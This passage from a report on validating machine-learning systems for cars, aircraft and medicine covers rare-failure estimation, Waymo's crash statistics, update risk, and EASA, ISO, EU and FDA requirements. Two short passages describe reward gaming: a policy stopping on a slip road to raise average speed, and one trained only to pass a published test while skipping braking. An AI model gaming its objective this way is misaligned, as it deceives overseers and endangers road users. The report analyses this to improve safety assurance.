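Here $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\mu$ is the estimated probability of failure. The same weighting made estimates from patient records unstable because the doctors had already chosen the treatments, whereas engineers can choose $q$ in a simulator.

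Suppose one number describes how suddenly a pedestrian steps out, it follows a bell curve, and the car fails whenever that number is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. That happens in about one encounter in a million. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need about 98 million simulated encounters to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10 per cent. If they instead sample from a bell curve centred on the failure threshold, half of the simulated encounters end in failure. Each failure is then given less weight to correct for the shift, so one right at the threshold counts as 1/79,000 of a failure. About 540 encounters give the same precision this way.

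The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the car also fails when the pedestrian is 4.75 standard deviations slower than average, the true failure probability is two in a million. But the shifted sample will practically never include such a slow pedestrian, so the engineers will still report one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

For this reason, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, first use adaptive stress testing to find failures and then build $q$ around them. They want $q$ to reproduce the known failures while preserving the variety of the original distribution. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, instead fit a fast statistical model to the results so far, use it to predict where the system will fail, and run the slow simulator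 there. Neither approach guarantees finding every kind of failure.

The larger problem is that all these estimates describe the simulated world. If the real spread of pedestrians' behaviour in the example is 10 per cent wider than the engineers assumed, the threshold is only 4.32 standard deviations from the average, and the true failure probability is almost eight in a million instead of one. More simulation would not reveal this error. The engineers would need real observations of unusually sudden movements by pedestrians, which are scarce for the same reason that the failures are rare.

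Simulator errors can raise the simulated failure rate, as when replayed traffic never brakes and causes extra collisions, or lower it, as when a simulated camera never has glare. Engineers can compare the simulator with real driving on frequent events, such as hard braking, but they must assume it is equally accurate for rare ones. It is therefore safer to treat a low simulated failure rate as one part of the safety argument and a simulated failure as something to reproduce on a test track.

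### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the smallest distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares its crash rate with police records for ordinary vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

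The crash counts in the table are approximate and calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from these counts with the same exact Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rate intervals, and they treat the human rate as known.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
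| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so the main doubts are about the comparison. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because it assumes that 32 per cent of them are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The figure for serious injuries depends on three crashes, and Waymo classifies a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91 per cent instead of 95.

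An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below the human rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent below, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

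The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list, the engineer Philip Koopman makes the more basic criticism that companies can choose a flattering baseline. For instance, they can count only crashes that were mostly their fault, or compare their record in easy driving conditions with an average that includes hard ones. Koopman also argues that a low overall crash rate isn't enough if the system drives negligently or moves risk from one group of people to another.

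Waymo's method avoids the first of these baselines, and its results don't suggest that it has moved risk onto people outside cars. Its rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93 per cent below the human rate, and its rate for cyclists was 86 per cent below. The second baseline is harder to rule out. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

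The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is reasonable if the question is whether the taxis reduce injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that they drive as well as a careful person would.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent below the human rate at junctions, but only 48 per cent below it for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published figures don't separate the rear-end crashes in which the Waymo car was in front. A validator would want to know how many of those followed braking that a human driver would not have expected.

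The record still can't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately. It instead cites a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but it doesn't cover crashes that only a machine would cause, because the simulated crashes all came from human driving.

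### What an update does to past miles

Waymo's 271 million miles combine driving by all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool versions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the effect of the service as a whole, but it provides weaker evidence about the most recent version.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because a correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can make the system. In some large programs with a long history of corrections, the next correction was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Learned policies need even more caution because retraining can change unrelated behaviour.

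Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an update has introduced a fault that causes a fatal crash every 10 million miles. This possibility adds an expected 0.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the death rate for human drivers. Miles driven before the update cannot reduce that figure. If the new version then drives 30 million miles without such a crash, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 1 in 2,000.

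Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a version that stays in use for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles. At the fleet's average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes in that time, but only 0.2 serious ones. A doubling of injury crashes would probably stand out. But even if an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, there would be a 17 per cent chance of seeing none in four weeks. Driving 275 million miles on one version would take about 16 months, and few developers would leave known faults uncorrected for that long.

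Miles driven before an update remain useful if engineers can show that the update didn't affect what those miles tested. They can run the new version through recordings of past near misses, repeat the searches for rare failures, and compare its decisions with those of the old version. They can also release it to a few cars first. These checks work best for faults that show up often. A fault that causes one death in a billion miles could go undetected for years, because a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need more than 14 years to rule it out with 95 per cent confidence.

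## What do standards and regulators require for each kind of learning?

Because no realistic test can rule out very rare failures, regulators also ask how developers built a learned component. The right questions depend on the training method, since labels, rewards and demonstrations go wrong in different ways. Most texts that address this are non-binding proposals, guidance or voluntary standards. However, a regulator can give a standard practical force by accepting it as a means of compliance, which is an agreed way to show that a product meets the rules.

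### Aviation

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much human involvement they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2. It covers "machine learning (ML) and its deep learning (DL) subset". The paper isn't binding, and EASA warns that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can refer to the objectives in a certification review item, a document used to settle open issues in a particular project, so an aircraft maker may have to address the objectives before any rule exists.

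The objectives suit a supervised model such as the taxiing aircraft's sign detector. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), applicants must put numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout the operational design domain, including edge cases. For the sign detector, this would include evidence of stable behaviour in rain, at dusk and on signs with faded paint.

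The operational design domain also has to substitute for traceability, because nobody can trace the numbers inside a network to individual requirements. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers show that the system produced an output under the declared conditions, instead of showing which written rule led to it. This is a weak substitute, because a network can still fail under those conditions, for example by missing a faded sign on a clear day at an approved airport.

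*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA also leaves the choice of tools and processes to applicants. The paper proposes describing how people will use the system, breaking the system into functions, and then deriving the learned component's domain from those functions. Leaving the choice to applicants is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but two applicants could claim to meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

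EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules cover "data-driven AI-based systems (supervised and unsupervised machine learning)", according to the announcement reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. (Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels.) EASA would extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

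According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal also covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes both systems that keep learning in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Because of this last exclusion, nobody has to tackle the hardest statistical problem, showing that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.

These rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

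### Reinforcement learning enters the guidance

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, released on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to "additional AI techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI" (EASA, 2026). Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. The comment period closed on 12 August. Like Issue 2, Proposed Issue 03 isn't binding.

According to mefby, the draft covers whether training data, scenarios or stated knowledge are correct, complete and representative, and whether the system generalises beyond them. Scenarios are the natural counterpart of a data set for a policy that learns by acting. A requirement for complete scenarios could have exposed the weakness in Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle, which had probably rarely started a training run right beside the obstacle.

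However, a complete set of scenarios would not expose a wrong reward. The simulated cars that stopped on the slip road to raise the average speed would do so in every representative sample of motorway traffic. A safety case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning also needs evidence about the reward, such as the crash rate above which the reward no longer favours driving, and about differences between the simulator and the real world.

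The draft also proposes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. A person may watch from a distance and step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system may take the place of an attentive human. The person depends on the alert, so they won't step in if the policy fails without detecting the danger. An independent system doesn't depend on the alert, but it may miss the same hazard if it uses the same camera or similar training data.

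Under another proposal, EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Applicants could also collect experience in "shadow operations". This evidence is much more useful for a sign detector, which receives nearly the same images as it would in use, than for a steering policy, for which shadow operation is only an open-loop test.

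### Standards that support the aviation rules

A joint group of the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, reports that the standard was still in development in September 2025. The group expects regulators to recognise it as a means of compliance.

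The standard follows the W-shaped process, including verification on the aircraft's own hardware. That step matters because a network can behave differently after engineers compress it for a small chip. The standard also reuses the existing guidelines for avionics software (DO-178C) and hardware (DO-254) as much as possible.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications, using "issue papers" to work out what evidence each project needs. Its 2024 roadmap leaves broader standards for later. The FAA can therefore fit the evidence to a particular policy or detector, but the next applicant knows less in advance about what it will accept.

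### Voluntary methods outside aviation

AMLAS and AMLAS-RL are both voluntary. AMLAS is a process for building a safety case for a component trained by supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, replacing the data sets with training and test plans.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club made a smaller change for the same reason. In SCSC-153B, its objectives for autonomous systems, it reworded an objective that had referred to "training, test and verification data", because the phrase implied that the system used supervised learning. Under the old wording, a team that trained a braking policy in a simulator and had no fixed data set to show an assessor could either invent one to satisfy the objective or conclude that the objective didn't apply.

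For spacecraft, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has published a machine learning qualification handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. Like other ECSS handbooks, it offers guidance, while ECSS standards contain the requirements that a customer can write into a contract.

ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle specification published in 2024, is also voluntary. It covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles, so whether it applies depends on the component's role in the car, not on how the component learned. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data, test the result, argue that it is safe enough and monitor it in use. The specification complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A detector missing a pedestrian in fog and a cloned policy drifting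 out of its lane both fall mainly under ISO 21448.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure it. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but other methods can make up for the gap. For Class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. The report also considers how the technology is used, for instance whether it makes safety decisions itself. It describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

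These classes are a useful alternative to sorting systems by training method. A network could belong in Class II if it reads a few bounded sensor values and engineers can check its outputs mathematically, or in Class III if it steers from raw video and nobody knows what measures would compensate for the missing proof. In both cases, the network could have learned from labels, rewards or demonstrations.

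### European and American law

The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

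The article doesn't give a number for "appropriate". Draft European standards are meant to supply the detail, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Once the European Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the requirements it covers.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The adopted text applies Article 15 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

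Article 15 applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Act amends the laws for those sectors so that regulators must take its requirements into account when they write new technical rules. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response.

The Act makes some assumptions about training. Article 10 sets requirements for training, validation and testing data sets, wording of the kind that the Safety-Critical Systems Club removed from its objective. Simulated driving also produces data, but which data are representative depends on the policy that is driving. Article 15 mentions "feedback loops", but only for systems that continue to learn after release, whose biased outputs might become later training data. A cloned policy that no longer learns has a different kind of loop, because its steering determines what its camera sees next. The duty of resilience could cover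 this loop if assessors interpret it to include recovery from the system's own errors.

In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorisation to sell most higher-risk medical devices, but the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI is not binding. The ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which the agency published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2021, include keeping training and test data independent and testing under clinically relevant conditions. Both principles suit a pneumonia detector. The AI Clinician's developers also tested it on patients from other hospitals, but those patients had received their doctors' treatment, so even independent data couldn't show how patients would fare if doctors followed the system's advice.

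The agency also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the planned changes to the model, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For a treatment policy, the plan should limit how much the recommendations may change, because retraining changed most of those made by Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy.

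*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examines what makers of authorised AI devices report, and argues that approval can't permanently establish trustworthiness because patients and patterns of use change. It recommends continued monitoring, with measures such as recalibration ready if performance falls. It finds strong agreement between regulatory frameworks and the principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy AI. However, President Trump revoked one of the frameworks it names, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

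| Text | Status | Demands for a supervised model | Demands for a policy trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Generalisation bounds, sound data, stable behaviour across the domain | Left to a later issue |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for Levels 1 and 2 | Left to a later extension |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | As in Issue 2, extended to Level 3 | Sound scenarios and evidence of generalisation |
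| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | Voluntary | Data requirements and a six-stage safety case | The same stages, with training and test plans in place of data sets |
| SCSC-153B | Voluntary | Assurance objectives | The same objectives, one of them reworded to fit |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety requirements, tests and monitoring for AI in road vehicles | No separate scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, with duties starting in stages | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | The same |
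| US Good Machine Learning Practice | Guidance | Independent test data and clinically relevant tests | The same |

### Where imitation learning falls

The table has no column for imitation learning because EASA has no separate category for it. EASA divides machine learning into "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning techniques" in slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The scope of NPA 2025-07 doesn't mention imitation learning either, and Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish between training methods.

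Behaviour cloning fits easily under supervised learning, which EASA defined in a 2021 draft as learning a function from inputs to outputs using examples that pair the two. For instance, the input could be a recorded camera image and the output the driver's braking. DAgger also fits, since it trains on states paired with the expert's corrections, even though the policy has to act to produce those states. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder to place, because it infers a reward from demonstrations and then usually trains a policy by reinforcement.

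A cloned policy still undergoes some closed-loop testing, because a manufacturer has to show that the whole aircraft or car is safe. In AMLAS, engineers test the component within the complete system at the deployment stage. But an unsafe policy could meet the requirements specific to learning. An applicant could use independent recordings from every road and kind of weather in the operational design domain to put a tight bound on how often the policy disagrees with drivers. The bound would be correct, but the policy could still drive off the road. In nuPlan, the planner that best predicted human driving, PDM-Open, drove poorly itself.

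One way to close this gap is to include the car's own state in the definition of the domain. Engineers usually define the domain by conditions outside the vehicle, such as road type, weather and traffic. If they also included the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its heading and its speed, recordings of competent drivers would cover only a small part of the domain. EASA's requirement for stable behaviour throughout the domain would then mean testing the policy from the states its own mistakes lead to.

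The problem also arises in policies that aren't copied from people. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and researchers have trained networks to reproduce its large table of scores for possible manoeuvres. The training is supervised, but the network's advice changes the drone's path and therefore the network's next input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the use of Reluplex, a formal verification program, to prove ten properties of early versions of these networks. Such properties concern individual decisions, for instance what the network advises when another aircraft is far away. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers also need a model of how each moves after every decision.

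Limiting rules to certain learning methods could discourage safer training. Suppose a developer clones a taxiing policy from pilots and finds that it can't recover when it drifts. Further training with reinforcement learning in a simulator might fix this, but it would also take the policy outside the current scope of NPA 2025-07. The developer could still seek approval, but would have no settled rules to follow. Training on more recordings of pilots would keep the policy within scope, but might not help.

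### Should the rules ignore the training method?

A regulator could avoid these problems by judging only what the system does. UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, does this for automated lane keeping. If a slower car cuts in and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision satisfies

$$t > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

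Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a hard braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision exceeds 1.18 seconds, a gap of 11.8 metres. A tester can check this without knowing whether engineers wrote the braking rule by hand or trained it.

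This approach treats equally dangerous systems the same way. It also suits systems that combine methods, such as the driving policy that Waymo and Google researchers trained on a sum of imitation and reinforcement learning objectives. It goes out of date more slowly, too. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and released a draft covering reinforcement learning four and a half years later. By then, Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million miles without a human driver.

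If behaviour were the only evidence, a regulator would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to check a car's death rate and over 100,000 years of testing to check a catastrophic failure rate in aviation. Evidence about training can't replace that much testing by itself, but it can reveal a fault that behavioural tests would be unlikely to trigger. For example, an engineer can read a reward function and find, before any crash, that it penalises a collision less than leaving the road.

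Developers can also train a policy specifically to pass a published test. Suppose a developer rewards a policy only for passing the cut-in test. With a gap of 11 metres in the example above, the test doesn't require the policy to avoid the collision, so the policy gets no reward for braking to soften the impact and could score perfectly without doing so. Regulators can vary the tests and keep some secret, but which variations are worth trying depends on how the system was trained. For example, hospital markers on X-rays matter for a network trained on images from several hospitals, while starting a car half a metre from the centre of its lane matters most for a policy trained only on examples of people driving well.

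Standards should set the same limits on harm for every learning method. Learning by imitation doesn't in itself make a car safer for pedestrians, so the tolerable risk shouldn't depend on the method. The evidence required should differ, because labels, rewards and demonstrators each need their own checks. AMLAS-RL already takes roughly this approach, using the same stages as AMLAS but different evidence within them.

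Engineers should test a component in closed loop if its outputs affect its later inputs, whatever its training method. A pedestrian detector needs such a test once it is in the car, because each detection can make the car brake and change the next image. Engineers could test the detector and the braking policy together. A cloned policy would also need the closed-loop test, even if it is classified as supervised learning.
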